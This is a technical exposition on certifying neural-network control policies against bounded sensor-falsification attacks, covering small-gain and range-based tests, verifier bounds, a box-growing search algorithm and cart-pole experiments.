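The certificate now needs the gain of the residual π(y) − K0 y for measurements up to y∞. If the motor has a limit, a bound over all measurements is useless. For very large measurements, the action is negligible next to K0 y, so the residual is nearly −K0 y. A residual of exactly −K0 y cancels the linear part and leaves the unstable plant uncontrolled, so condition (2) has to fail. In the example, a bound over all measurements would give β2 = 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

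No other test could certify such a loop globally either. If the action in the example never exceeds 3.6, the motor removes at most 0.72 per step. When the state is above 7.2, the plant adds more than that, so no policy can bring the state back. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) accordingly calls hard actuator limits on unstable plants "inherently regional".

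This certificate needs a Lipschitz bound on the difference between the network and a linear function with gain K0 over a limited range of inputs, but many Lipschitz tools bound the whole network over all inputs. Subtracting K0 from the range of the Jacobian lets bound propagation replace the sampling that Wang and colleagues used. LipSDP can be adapted similarly by subtracting K0 times the input change from the output change in its quadratic expression, and the problem remains a semidefinite program.

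Calafiore and El Ghaoui write the controller in a form that makes the subtraction explicit:

η = φ(W η + U y + b), u = K y + V η + d,

where η collects the outputs of all the neurons and φ applies the activation functions. Ordinary layered networks are a special case. The slope of the policy is then

K + V (I − D W)⁻¹ D U,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation functions' slopes. Subtracting K0 gives the slope of the residual, and limiting D to the slopes that can occur for |y| ≤ y∞ makes the bound local. Their own stability test instead moves K into the plant and describes the neurons by quadratic constraints. A designer can take advantage of this form before training. If the direct term K y stabilises the plant by itself, the rest of the controller is the residual, and standard local tools apply to it without any subtraction.

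Here too, using a Lipschitz constant in place of the gain reduces the certified attack. In the example with K0 = −3, the residual has gain 1.2 up to |y| = 2, but its slope there is 2.4. Using the slope raises β2 to 0.96 and cuts the certified attack from 0.47 to 0.04. Shrinking the region to y∞ = 1.04 brings it back up to about 0.24.

Some methods compare the network with a controller other than K0 y. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) considers networks trained to imitate model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead at every time step. If the largest difference between the network and the predictive controller is below a threshold, the state stays within its limits. Near the target the predictive controller is linear, so the difference is exactly a residual policy, and the state converges to the target if the local Lipschitz constant of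 this difference meets a further condition. The approach requires a stabilising controller that the network closely imitates, and a policy trained by trial and reward usually has no such controller.

The policy can also be analyzed without splitting it. A ReLU policy is linear in each of finitely many regions, and *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) proves stability if the closed-loop matrix has Euclidean norm below 1 in every region. This test takes the sign of the feedback into account. The policy with slopes −3 and −2 passes, since the closed-loop factors are 0.5 and 0.7. But the test assumes exact readings of the full state, and no policy can pass it for the pole on the cart. The lean follows θ[t+1] = θ[t] + 0.02 ω[t], so the closed-loop matrix always has a row containing 1 and 0.02, which makes its norm greater than 1. To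 use the test there, the designer would first have to find coordinates in which the state shrinks at every step.

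## Replacing the gain with a certified range of outputs

A policy's gain is its largest ratio of action to measurement, even if that ratio occurs only for small measurements. Suppose the heater in the room example has limited power, so the policy's action is three times the measurement for measurements up to 0.5 in magnitude and stays at 1.5 in magnitude beyond that. The gain is 3, so β2 = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and condition (2) fails. But an action of at most 1.5 can never move the room's temperature far, because half of any excess warmth disappears at every step.

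Wang and colleagues base their stronger test, Theorem 1, on the size of the action instead of the ratio. The test uses the fact that every measurement within some bound ȳ produces an action within some bound ū. Neural network verifiers can prove statements of this form.

### Three conditions on four bounds

In the theorem, the vectors ȳ, ū, ᾱ and δ̄ contain bounds on each component of the measurement, the action, and the uncertainty block's input and output, respectively. Every entry of the vector w̄ equals w∞. Each entry of the matrix G_yu is the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response from one component of the action to one component of the measurement. The largest row sum of G_yu is the peak gain g_yu. The other matrices are defined the same way, and all inequalities hold component by component.

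- Policy range: if |y| ≤ ȳ, then |π(y)| ≤ ū.
- Uncertainty range: if |α| ≤ ᾱ at every step up to t, then |δ[t]| ≤ δ̄.
- Feedback inequality: G_yw w̄ + G_yu ū + G_yδ δ̄ ≤ ȳ and G_αw w̄ + G_αu ū + G_αδ δ̄ ≤ ᾱ.

If all three hold, the signals stay within the four bounds at every step, and the state stays within

x̄ = G_xw w̄ + G_xu ū + G_xδ δ̄.

The designer can compare x̄, ȳ and ū directly with the limits of the plant, the sensors and the motor. Finding four suitable vectors takes an iterative search.

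In the room example δ̄ = 0.1ᾱ, so the second half of the feedback inequality reads 0.4ū + 0.2ᾱ ≤ ᾱ, and ᾱ = 0.5ū satisfies it. The first half then becomes

w∞ + 0.5ū ≤ ȳ.

For the limited heater, ū = 1.5 for every measurement. The test therefore bounds the measurement by w∞ + 0.75 for every w∞, and the room always stays within 0.75 degrees of its target.

Bounding each measurement component separately also tightens the bound on the action. Suppose a cart-pole policy pushes with 50 newtons per radian of lean plus 1 newton per metre of cart position, and the box allows 0.1 radian and 2 metres. The action is at most 5 + 2 = 7 newtons. A single gain of 51, multiplied by the largest measurement, 2, would give a bound of 102 newtons. A better choice of units would narrow the difference, but the range test does not depend on units.

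Ranges can also describe behaviour that has no finite gain. If the policy outputs a small action at a zero measurement, ū includes it, and δ̄ can include a constant draught in the room. The bound on the model error only has to hold while α stays within ᾱ, so the range test does not need the fourth condition that a local γΔ required.

### Why the signals stay within the bounds

The proof uses induction over time, like the one for the small-gain conditions. At step 0 the measurement contains only the attack, and the feedback inequality keeps it within ȳ. The policy range then bounds u[0], the feedback inequality bounds α[0], and the uncertainty range bounds δ[0].

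Now suppose all four bounds hold up to step T − 1. The measurement y[T] is a sum of past actions, past model errors and the attack so far, each multiplied by a term of an impulse response. If we replace every impulse-response term by its absolute value and every signal by its bound, the sum is at most the left side of the feedback inequality, so |y[T]| ≤ ȳ. The bounds on u[T], α[T] and δ[T] follow in that order.

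Wang and colleagues call the box formed by the four bounds a positively invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. However, their theorem covers only runs that start from the zero state, not runs that start from any state within x̄. For the pole on the cart, a box of leans and turning speeds has a corner where the pole leans as far as the box allows and is still turning outward. One step later the pole leans further and so leaves the box, whatever the policy does, because θ[t+1] = θ[t] + 0.02 ω[t]. The states that the plant can reach from rest, with signals inside the four bounds, form an invariant set, but this set is usually not a box.

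Other methods search directly for an invariant set of states. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) treats the plant and a given policy as one function from the current state to the next, and uses a verifier to prove that this function maps a box into itself. Boxes rarely fit a strongly nonlinear loop, so the method first trains an invertible network to change the coordinates. It found invariant sets for all 45 test systems, with policies that read the true state. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses a linear change of coordinates, which slants the boxes. This method can include bounded sensor errors if the verifier bounds the policy over a correspondingly larger box.

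### How a verifier proves a range

A verifier replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one below it and one above it, over the inputs that the neuron can receive. It substitutes these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the measurement, until it has lower and upper bounds on the action that are linear in the measurement. The extremes of a linear function over a box lie at corners, so they are easy to compute. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones, where the lines fit better, and repeats the calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains this procedure for the verifier α,β-CROWN, which can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

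The policy for the limited heater can be written as a network with two neurons:

u = 3 relu(y + 0.5) − 3 relu(y − 0.5) − 1.5.

For measurements up to 1, bounding each neuron separately gives |u| ≤ 3, because it allows the first neuron to reach its maximum while the second is off. Bounding each neuron by a line in y instead accounts for both neurons receiving the same measurement. Over this range, the first neuron's output is at most 0.75(y + 1), and the second's is at least s(y − 0.5) for any slope s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.75, the terms in y cancel, leaving u ≤ 1.875. Splitting the range at y = 0 and choosing new lines in each half gives the exact bound, 1.5.

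An annual competition compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which grew out of the CROWN method that Wang and colleagues used, came first in both 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA in the next three places. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. A team at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. The 2026 networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, so the size of the cart-pole policy is no obstacle.

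Some tools in the competition report results that are not proofs. SobolBox, for example, can report that a property holds after sampling the network, and its developer describes such results as unsound. NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Many verification algorithms also implicitly assume exact real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues point out, whereas a computer runs the network with rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for these errors when it runs on a CPU. With other tools, the designer can enlarge ū by a bound on the rounding error.

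### Comparison with the small-gain conditions

Any loop that satisfies the three small-gain conditions also passes the range test. Wang and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2 by constructing the four bounds from Y and a, the values at which the bounds on y and α settle after repeated passes around the loop, as in the matrix form of the conditions. Y equals the left side of condition (3). They set every component of ȳ to Y, of ū to γπ Y, of ᾱ to a and of δ̄ to γΔ a. Condition (3) keeps Y within y∞, so the policy range follows from the policy gain. The uncertainty range follows from the gain of Δ. The feedback inequality holds because one more pass leaves Y and a unchanged and no row sum of a matrix such as G_yu exceeds the peak gain g_yu. For the room with policy gain 0.8 and an attack of 0.6, the construction gives ȳ = 1, ū = 0.8, ᾱ = 0.4 and δ̄ = 0.04.

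The limited heater is a counterexample to the converse. On the cart-pole, the range test certified attacks about five times as large. Theorem 2 assumes that the verifier's range is at least as tight as γπ Y. If the range is looser, a designer who also has a valid policy gain can use the smaller of the two bounds.

The range test offers no advantage for a linear policy with one measurement. If u = Ky, the largest action over the box is |K|ȳ, and the feedback inequality for the room becomes w∞ + 0.5|K|ȳ ≤ ȳ, which is condition (3). Like a gain, a symmetric range does not capture the sign of the feedback.

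### Bounded but not necessarily stable

For the limited heater, the bound w∞ + 0.75 does not shrink to zero with the attack, so it does not establish input-output stability. With the miswired thermostat, u = +3y near zero, no proof could establish it. Without model error, the room then follows

x[t+1] = 1.1 x[t] + 0.6 w[t]

for small measurements. A single false reading of 0.001 starts a deviation that grows by 10 per cent per step. After about 70 steps the heater reaches its limit, and the room settles 0.6 degrees too warm, although the attack ended long before. With the worst model error it settles at 0.75, so the certified bound is exact.

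With the thermostat wired correctly, so that u = −3y near zero, the range test still gives a bound of 0.75 degrees. This is far too high for small attacks, since an attack of 0.01 can change the room temperature by at most 0.0075 degrees. The bound is exact for large attacks, because at w∞ = 1.25 the attacker can make the thermometer read low enough to keep the heater at full power, and the deviation then approaches 0.75 degrees.

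Splitting off a linear part of the controller makes the range test's bound exact for small attacks. If the designer treats −3y as part of the plant, the residual is zero for measurements up to 0.5. The range test then bounds the room's deviation by 0.75 w∞ for attacks up to about 0.28.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 does not show that x = 0 is stable. They argue that this makes no significant difference under a persistent attack, because the state deviates by a finite, nonzero amount either way. They are right for a requirement such as "the room stays within 1 degree of its target", which both versions of the limited heater meet under every attack.

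The difference matters when the attack is weak or stops. An operator who disconnects a compromised sensor expects the plant to recover, but the miswired room stays too warm. Even without an attacker, a slight disturbance would push it away from its target. A designer who needs recovery must prove stability separately, for instance with a Lyapunov function, which is positive away from the target and decreases at every step. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to check this decrease over a region, with a small tolerance to handle the target itself.

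But a test that required stability would reject some useful controllers. Consider the unstable plant x[t+1] = 1.1 x[t] + 0.2 u[t] and a policy that outputs zero for measurements of magnitude up to 0.2 and −3 times the excess beyond that. The policy has slope zero at the origin, so the state drifts away from zero. With K0 = −3, the residual is 3y inside the dead zone and stays at ±0.6 outside it. The residual's gain is 3, which gives β2 = 1.2, so the gain test fails. Its range is 0.6 for all measurements, so the range test bounds the state by 1.2 w∞ + 0.24. After a tiny disturbance, the state settles at 0.24 or −0.24, which may be acceptable.

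### Policies that jump

The policy range limits only the size of the action, so the action may jump between neighbouring measurements. For example, a thermostat that has only full heating and full cooling applies u = −1.5 for positive measurements and +1.5 otherwise. As positive measurements approach zero, the ratio of the action's size to the measurement grows without limit, so no finite gain exists. The range is still 1.5, and the bounds for the limited heater apply unchanged. Even without an attack or model error, the room ends up alternating between 0.2 degrees too warm and 0.2 degrees too cold.

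Jumps are common in practice. Wang and colleagues mention rounding, switching logic and certain defences against adversarial inputs as causes. They certified a cart-pole policy after rounding its output to discrete levels. Such rounding is easy to handle because it never reverses the order of two actions, so the designer can verify the network without the rounding and then round both ends of the certified range.

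Some rounded policies have a finite gain, so the small-gain conditions still apply to them, but the gain can be high just past a jump. If the room's policy is 0.8y rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, the action jumps from 0 to 0.5 at y = 0.3125. The gain up to y = 1 is therefore 1.6, β2 is 0.8 and the certified attack is 0.2. With the range test and ȳ = 0.93, just below the next jump, the action is at most 0.5 and the certified attack rises to 0.93 − 0.25 = 0.68.

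If the rounding happens inside the network, the verifier has to support it. PyRAT handles the floor function, which rounds down, and the 2026 competition included traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only the sign of their input. Li and colleagues list a selection of α,β-CROWN operations, none of which is a rounding or step function.

Tests with random noise are a poor guide to how a rounded policy behaves under attack. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the state readings and finds that, at higher noise levels, policies that use coarsely rounded numbers do as well as full-precision ones or better. The paper explains that rounding often filters out small noise, but that equally small noise can sometimes push a reading into the next interval. An attacker can do this deliberately whenever the reading is close to a threshold.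 The range test already allows for this, since its bounds hold even if the attacker could choose any action within ū at every step.

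## How the region of validity is searched

The policy gain γπ depends on the region over which the designer computes it. That region must contain every measurement the attack can cause, and those measurements depend in turn on the policy gain. The designer therefore guesses a bound y∞, computes the gain for measurements up to y∞ and checks the three conditions. If they hold, the proof by induction applies regardless of how the designer chose the bound, so a bad guess only wastes computing time.

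### How the certified attack depends on the region

Solving condition (3) for the attack gives the largest attack that a trial region certifies:

w∞ = (1 − β2) y∞ / M,

where M is the bracket in condition (3). A larger y∞ leaves more room for the signals, but it usually raises γπ and therefore β2, so the certified attack can go either way.

The room example with model error γΔ = 0.1 has M = 1 and β2 = 0.5 γπ. Suppose the policy is odd (π(−y) = −π(y)) and its slope is 0.8 for |y| up to 1, 1.6 for |y| between 1 and 2, and 4 beyond that. The last column uses the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope in the region, instead of the gain.

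| y∞ | Largest action | γπ | β2 | Certified attack | With the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.3 | none |
| 3 | 6.4 | 2.13 | 1.07 | none | none |

Widening the region from 1 to 2 adds 1 degree of range. The largest action rises by 1.6, which can return 0.8 degrees to the measurement, so the certified attack grows by 0.2 degrees. Beyond 2, each extra degree of range allows 4 more units of action, which can return 2 more degrees to the measurement, so the certified attack falls. It reaches zero at y∞ = 2.8, where condition (2) fails.

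For a policy that flattens out, enlarging the region can keep increasing the certified attack indefinitely. If the action were 0.8y up to |y| = 1 and stayed at 0.8 in magnitude beyond that, the gain would be 0.8 for every larger region, and the certified attack would be 0.6 y∞, which grows without limit as y∞ increases.

With the Lipschitz constant, the largest certified attack is 0.6, at y∞ = 1. Just past that point, the constant doubles and the certified attack drops to 0.2, then rises to 0.4 at y∞ = 2. A search that starts near y∞ = 2 and moves only while the result improves would stop at 0.4.

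A grid of trial values avoids this problem. The gain never falls as the region grows, so a region between two neighbouring trial values a and b, with a < b, can certify at most b/a times what a certifies. If each trial value is 1 per cent larger than the last, the grid misses the best result in its range by at most 1 per cent. Covering the range from 0.1 to 10 takes about 460 values.

The region that certifies the largest attack does not give the tightest bound on the measurement. For an attack of 0.7, every y∞ from 1.5 to 2.1 passes. Choosing y∞ = 2 gives a bound of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The designer then only needs to compute the gain up to 1.75, which lowers the bound to 1.63. Repeating this step gives 1.57 and eventually 1.5, the smallest y∞ that passes.

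### Algorithm 1

The range test needs a box of bounds on several signals instead of a single number y∞. Wang and colleagues find the box with their Algorithm 1, which starts from nothing and lets the box grow. They assume that the user supplies the matrix Γ, which bounds the model error, and limits on the state, the measurement and the action. For an unstable plant, the user also supplies a default linear policy Kd that stabilises it. The algorithm then runs as follows:

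1. Set the trial bounds y_ref and α_ref to zero.
2. Run a neural network verifier over all measurements with |y| ≤ y_ref. This gives a bound ū on the action, a linear part K of the policy and a bound ū0 on the residual that K leaves.
3. Set δ̄ = Γ α_ref, the largest model error that α_ref allows.
4. Compute the plant's impulse responses with K built in, and add up their absolute values to get the matrices G.
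5. Propagate the bounds through the plant: x̄ = G_xw w̄ + G_xu ū0 + G_xδ δ̄, and likewise for ȳ and ᾱ.
6. If any component of x̄, ȳ or ū exceeds its limit, stop and report failure.
7. If ȳ ≤ y_ref and ᾱ ≤ α_ref, stop and report success.
8. Otherwise set y_ref = (1 + ε)ȳ and α_ref = (1 + ε)ᾱ, with ε equal to one millionth, and return to step 2. Give up after 200 rounds.

Steps 2 and 3 ensure by construction that the policy range and the uncertainty range hold, so step 7 checks only the feedback inequality. If the bound on the model error holds only over a limited range, as with a linearised plant, the designer can recompute Γ from α_ref in every round.

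For the room no linear part is necessary, so K = 0 and ū0 = ū. The propagation step is

ȳ = w∞ + 0.4ū + 0.2α_ref and ᾱ = 0.4ū + 0.2α_ref.

In the first round all the trial bounds are zero, so ȳ includes only the attack. The second round adds the action that a measurement of that size can cause, and the third adds the model error that this action can cause.

| Round | ȳ for w∞ = 0.7 | ȳ for w∞ = 0.9 |
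|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 2.04 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 3.36 |
| 16 | 1.45 | 17.2 |

For an attack of 0.7, the measurement bound converges to 1.5 and the state bound to 0.8. Once the trial bound has passed 1, each round reduces the remaining distance by 16 per cent. The factor 1 + ε lets the algorithm return success after about 70 rounds. Without it, the bounds would keep approaching 1.5 and, in exact arithmetic, never pass step 7.

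For an attack of 0.9, the trial bound in round 8 crosses 2, where the steep part of the policy begins. From then on, each increase is 1.8 times the previous one. If the room has a limit of 2 degrees, the algorithm stops in round 12.

### Searching for the largest attack

Algorithm 1 returns yes or no for a single attack size. To find the largest attack that a given state limit allows, Wang and colleagues run it in a binary search. This works because a box that passes for one attack also passes for every smaller one. In the room example, the box passes at 0.7 and fails at 0.9, and halving that interval ten times locates the threshold of 0.8 to within 0.0002.

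The largest certified attack depends on the state limit. It is 0.6 when the room temperature may deviate by 0.4 degrees, 0.7 when it may deviate by 0.8 degrees, and 0.8 when it may deviate by 1.2 degrees. Relaxing the limit further does not increase the certified attack, because no larger box passes.

Each round needs one verifier run and a few matrix products. The designer recomputes the impulse responses only when K changes. Ten halvings at 70 rounds each take 700 verifier runs, which require little computation for a network with a few dozen neurons but not for a large one. If K stays fixed, the designer can save many runs by starting each search from the box found for the largest attack certified so far, since a larger attack needs a box at least that big.

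A loop with a single measurement needs no binary search. As in the first table, one verifier run per trial region gives the certified attack directly, which for the room is ȳ − 0.5ū. With several measurements, the designer would have to guess the box's proportions as well as its size without Algorithm 1, which finds both automatically.

### What a failed search means

Suppose K stays the same in every round and the verifier never gives a smaller bound for a larger box. If some box passes the range test, the trial box starts inside it. The bounds on the action and the model error are then no larger than those for the passing box, so the next trial box also lies inside it, apart from the tiny enlargement by ε. So if the trial box grows past the user's limits, no box within those limits passes with any margin.

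Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. Step 2 can return a different K in each round, and the gains in step 4 change with it. A K that is poorly suited to a small box can push x̄ over its limit in an early round, even though another K would have passed. This does not affect successes, because step 7 uses only the bounds and the K of the current round.

The algorithm can also reject a valid loop because it stops after 200 rounds. For the linear policy u = 1.875y in the room, β2 is 0.94 and the measurement never exceeds 16 times the attack. But each round closes only 5 per cent of the remaining distance, so the algorithm would need more than 210 rounds. Raising ε to 0.001 reduces this to about 80 rounds and loosens the bound by at most 2 per cent.

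Even when no box passes, the loop may be safe. Whether the failure at 0.9 reflects a real danger depends on the sign of the policy, which the symmetric range does not record. If the thermostat is miswired, so that u = +π(y), an attacker who holds w at 0.9 can drive the temperature up without limit under the worst model error. If it is wired correctly, so that u = −π(y), the factor that carries the state over to the next step, 0.5 minus 0.2 times the policy's slope, lies between −0.3 and 0.34. Adding the effects of the attack and the model error gives

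|x| ≤ 0.2 π(0.9) / (1 − 0.34 − 0.1) = 0.144/0.56 ≈ 0.26,

and the same calculation bounds the state for an attack of any size.

The designer can recover part of this by moving K = −0.8 into the plant. The residual of the correctly wired policy is then zero up to |y| = 1 and reaches 0.8 at |y| = 2. The largest certified attack rises from 0.8 to 1.33.

### Separate bounds for each measurement

An attacker who falsifies one sensor widens the range of that reading much more than those of the others. With a single y∞ for all channels, the designer must bound the policy over that wide range in each one.

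Suppose the room has a second thermometer that the attacker cannot reach. The policy is u = 0.4y1 + h(y2), where y1 is the falsified reading and y2 is the second thermometer's reading. The function h is odd, with slope 0.4 up to |y2| = 1 and slope 4 beyond that. If the same bound applies to both readings, the best region is y∞ = 1, because any larger region includes the steep part of h. The largest certified attack is then 0.6.

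With separate bounds, y2 only has to cover the room's true deviation. For an attack of 3, Algorithm 1 settles on bounds of 4 for the falsified reading, 1 for the unaltered reading and 2 for the action. The certified attack is five times as large, and the steep part of h does not affect the result because the unaltered reading never reaches it. The pole on the cart has the same structure, since the attacker alters one of four readings.

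### Local small-gain theorems

Control theorists had studied small-gain conditions over a limited region long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In *A local small gain theorem for discrete-time systems*, Bourlès (1994) defined a local form of input-output stability and proved a small-gain theorem for it. He intended the theorem for linear systems disturbed by nonlinearities with only a local bound, a description that also fits a linear plant with a policy whose gain holds up to y∞. *Local lp-stability and local small gain theorem for discrete-time systems* (Bourlès, 1996) related this form of stability to Lyapunov stability and applied the theorem to a nonlinear system with a delay. *Correction to "Local lp-stability and local small gain theorem for discrete-time systems"* (Bourlès, 1998) pointed out an error in one of the 1996 article's proofs, concerning an observability property.

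A more recent theorem has almost the same form as the formula for the certified attack. Ho (2020), in *A System Level Approach to Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, considers a loop y = Δ(y) + w in which the output of Δ depends only on earlier inputs. (His Δ is the whole loop, not just the model error.) If the size of Δ(y) is at most γ times the size of y plus a constant β whenever y is smaller than ρ, the theorem covers every disturbance smaller than

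(1 − γ)ρ − β.

Setting γ = β2 and ρ = y∞ gives the numerator of the formula above, and dividing by M converts the disturbance into a sensor attack. The constant β accounts for a policy that acts even when the measurement is zero.

*On Local Input-Output Stability of Nonlinear Feedback Systems via Local Graph Separation* (Hilborne and Lanzon, 2022) describes a search for continuous-time systems. The designer chooses a bound M on the inputs and a bound N on the outputs, finds a gain function γ that is valid within both bounds, and checks that N > γ(M). If the check fails, the designer chooses a smaller M or a larger N and tries again. Enlarging N can raise γ, which is the same trade-off as in the search over y∞.

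Their numerical example is a lightly damped spring with a quadratic term:

ẍ + ẋ + 100x + 0.88x² = 3.53u.

Hilborne and Lanzon split the equation into a linear part with peak gain 0.5 and a block whose output is at most 0.25 times the square of its input, and they certify inputs with a peak below 1. Searching over regions certifies larger inputs from the same two numbers. If |x| stays within X and |u| within U, the linear part gives |x| ≤ 0.5(U + 0.25X²). This is at most X whenever U ≤ 2X − 0.25X², and the right side reaches its maximum of 4 at X = 4. The certificate therefore covers every input with a peak below 4. Hilborne and Lanzon call their limit of 1 quite conservative. Their theorem also allows for a second input at the other junction of the loop, which this equation does not have.

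Their proof relies on a signal's size growing continuously over time, so that it cannot skip over a forbidden range. In discrete time, a measurement can jump any distance between two steps, so the discrete-time proofs rely on the one-step delay in the loop instead. This is why Ho assumes that Δ responds only to earlier inputs.

*A Region-Dependent Gain Condition for Asymptotic Stability* (2015) covers loops that fail the ordinary small-gain test. It checks the small-gain condition separately in a region near the target and in another away from it.

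### Starting away from the target

As with the room that started 0.1 degrees too warm, a nonzero initial state uses up part of the region. With the policy switched off and no attack or model error, an initial state x[0] produces the measurements C Aᵗ x[0]. Let s be the peak of these measurements plus what the initial state adds through the model error. Condition (3) then becomes

β2 y∞ + M w∞ + s ≤ y∞,

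and the certified attack falls by s/M. Since s does not depend on y∞, the best region stays the same.

In the room, s is 1.25 times the initial deviation. With the policy from the table and y∞ = 2, the certified attack is 0.8 − 1.25|x[0]|. It is 0.3 for a room that starts 0.4 degrees off target and falls to zero at 0.64 degrees. In step 5 of Algorithm 1, the designer adds the peaks of the undisturbed response to x̄, ȳ and ᾱ.

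Ho treats the initial state as the first value of the disturbance, so no separate term is needed. This can be overly conservative in the peak norm, because a disturbance that occurs only at the start has the same norm as one of equal strength at every step. For the room, the size of a state disturbance that may recur at every step is multiplied by 2.5, twice the factor for the initial deviation.

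Even the smaller charge can be too high, because the peaks that it adds need not coincide. For an attack of 0.8, the formula leaves no room for any initial deviation. But suppose the room starts within 1.2 degrees of its target. The measurement is then at most 2, the action at most 2.4 and the model error at most 0.12, so the next state satisfies

|x| ≤ 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.12 = 1.2.

The same bound therefore holds at every later step, and the certificate covers every start within 1.2 degrees.

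This one-step check works for the room because the room has only one state variable. No box of states passes the check for the pole on the cart, because a pole that is at the edge of the box and still turning outward leaves the box at the next step. The designer must then accept the charge s or find a region of a different shape, such as an ellipsoid obtained from a Lyapunov function.

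## What the cart-pole experiments measured

Wang and colleagues used a cart-pole to compare the largest attack that the range test certifies for a given limit on the pole's lean with the largest attack that passes the three small-gain conditions (the gain test). They then attacked the loop to find out how far an attack can exceed the certified values while the loop stays safe.

### Training a policy that stays stable

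The policy was a three-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer. Wang and colleagues trained it for 2 million steps with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on the cart-pole task from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems. They note that many policies trained on this task earn a perfect score in the time allowed but become unstable if the simulation runs on. No certificate for unlimited time could cover such a policy, so they changed the reward at each step to

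r = 2 − (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) / (x_limᵀ Q x_lim + u_limᵀ R u_lim).

Here x_lim and u_lim are limits on the state and the action, and the matrices Q and R set the weight of each component. The reward is 2 when the state and the action are both zero, and it falls with the square of any deviation. All the results concern this one network, so they are weak evidence of how policies trained in the usual way would perform.

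The first experiment used the linearised cart-pole with no model error. The attacker falsified only the angle reading. The only requirement was that the pole's true angle stay within a limit, so the cart could roll any distance.

### The certified attacks in degrees

Wang and colleagues express every angle as a multiple of 0.014 degrees, the largest attack that passes the gain test. The table converts their figures. Its last column shows how far the tip of a 1-metre pole, the length used in their equations, moves or appears to move.

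| Quantity | Units | Degrees | At the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attack, gain test | 1 | 0.014 | 0.24 mm |
| Largest attack, range test, for the limit below | 5.3 | 0.074 | 1.3 mm |
| Limit on the lean | 50 | 0.70 | 12 mm |
| Attack level in the simulations | 5 | 0.070 | 1.2 mm |
| Largest lean under random noise | 5.2 | 0.073 | 1.3 mm |
| Largest lean under the designed attack | 31.4 | 0.44 | 7.7 mm |

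Both tests certify against only very small attacks. A sensor that divides a full turn into 4,096 steps has a rounding error of up to 0.044 degrees even without an attack. That is three times the largest error the gain test certifies against, but within the range test's limit.

The factor of 5.3 applies to a limit of 50 units. The gain test never certifies attacks above 1 unit, however far the pole may lean, because its conditions fail for larger attacks. The range test certifies larger attacks as the limit grows. When the limit is so tight that only attacks below 1 unit are safe, the two tests agree and the factor is 1. Wang and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that the method "could achieve" a result five times better on the cart-pole.

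### An attack as a lower bound

A certificate shows that the loop is safe up to some attack level. Judging how conservative that level is also requires an attack that makes the loop unsafe, because the true threshold must lie between the certified level and the level of that attack.

Wang and colleagues built theirs from the input that attains a linear system's peak gain. They moved a linear part of the policy into the plant and computed the impulse response g from a false angle reading to the true lean. To make the pole lean as far as possible at step T, the attacker applies

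w[t] = w∞ · sign(g(T − t)) for t = 0, …, T.

Every false reading then pushes the lean at step T in the same direction. If the loop were linear, the lean at that step would be w∞ times the sum of |g(t)| up to T. The real policy also has a residual, which the formula leaves out, so another sequence might produce a larger lean. The lower bound still holds, because the simulation includes the whole network and the pole reaches the lean shown there.

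The attacker can compute the whole sequence in advance and doesn't need to observe the cart during the attack. In the experiment, T was 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds. At attack level 5, the pole's lean reached 31.4 units. For comparison, Wang and colleagues fed the loop random false readings of the same maximum size for a million steps, or more than five hours of operation. The lean then had a standard deviation of 1.1 units and never exceeded 5.2.

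Suppose a designer had set a limit of 10 units. Attacks of level 5 would appear safe in the random test, with a margin of almost two, but the designed attack exceeds the limit threefold.

### Why random testing misses the resonance

When a linear loop settles under a constant false angle reading, the cart stops accelerating, so the action is zero and the pole stands upright. The cart has moved to where its position reading cancels the false angle reading in the policy. The positive and negative parts of the impulse response from the attack to the pole's lean therefore add up to zero.

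To tilt the pole, the attacker has to change the sign of the false reading in time with the loop's natural oscillation. Wang and colleagues say their attack excites this resonance, while random noise usually does not.

The reported numbers give a rough estimate of how long the loop swings after a disturbance. Here g(t) is the change in lean t steps after a single false reading of size one. If the loop responds almost linearly, the designed attack implies that Σ|g(t)| is at least 31.4/5 ≈ 6.3. Under independent random noise, the standard deviation of the lean is the standard deviation of the noise times √(Σ g(t)²). If the noise is spread evenly between −5 and 5, its standard deviation is 2.9, so √(Σ g(t)²) is about 0.38. For a response that lasts N steps, Σ|g(t)| is at most √N times √(Σ g(t)²). N must therefore be at least (6.3/0.38)², or about 270 steps, which means that one false reading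 affects the lean for more than five seconds.

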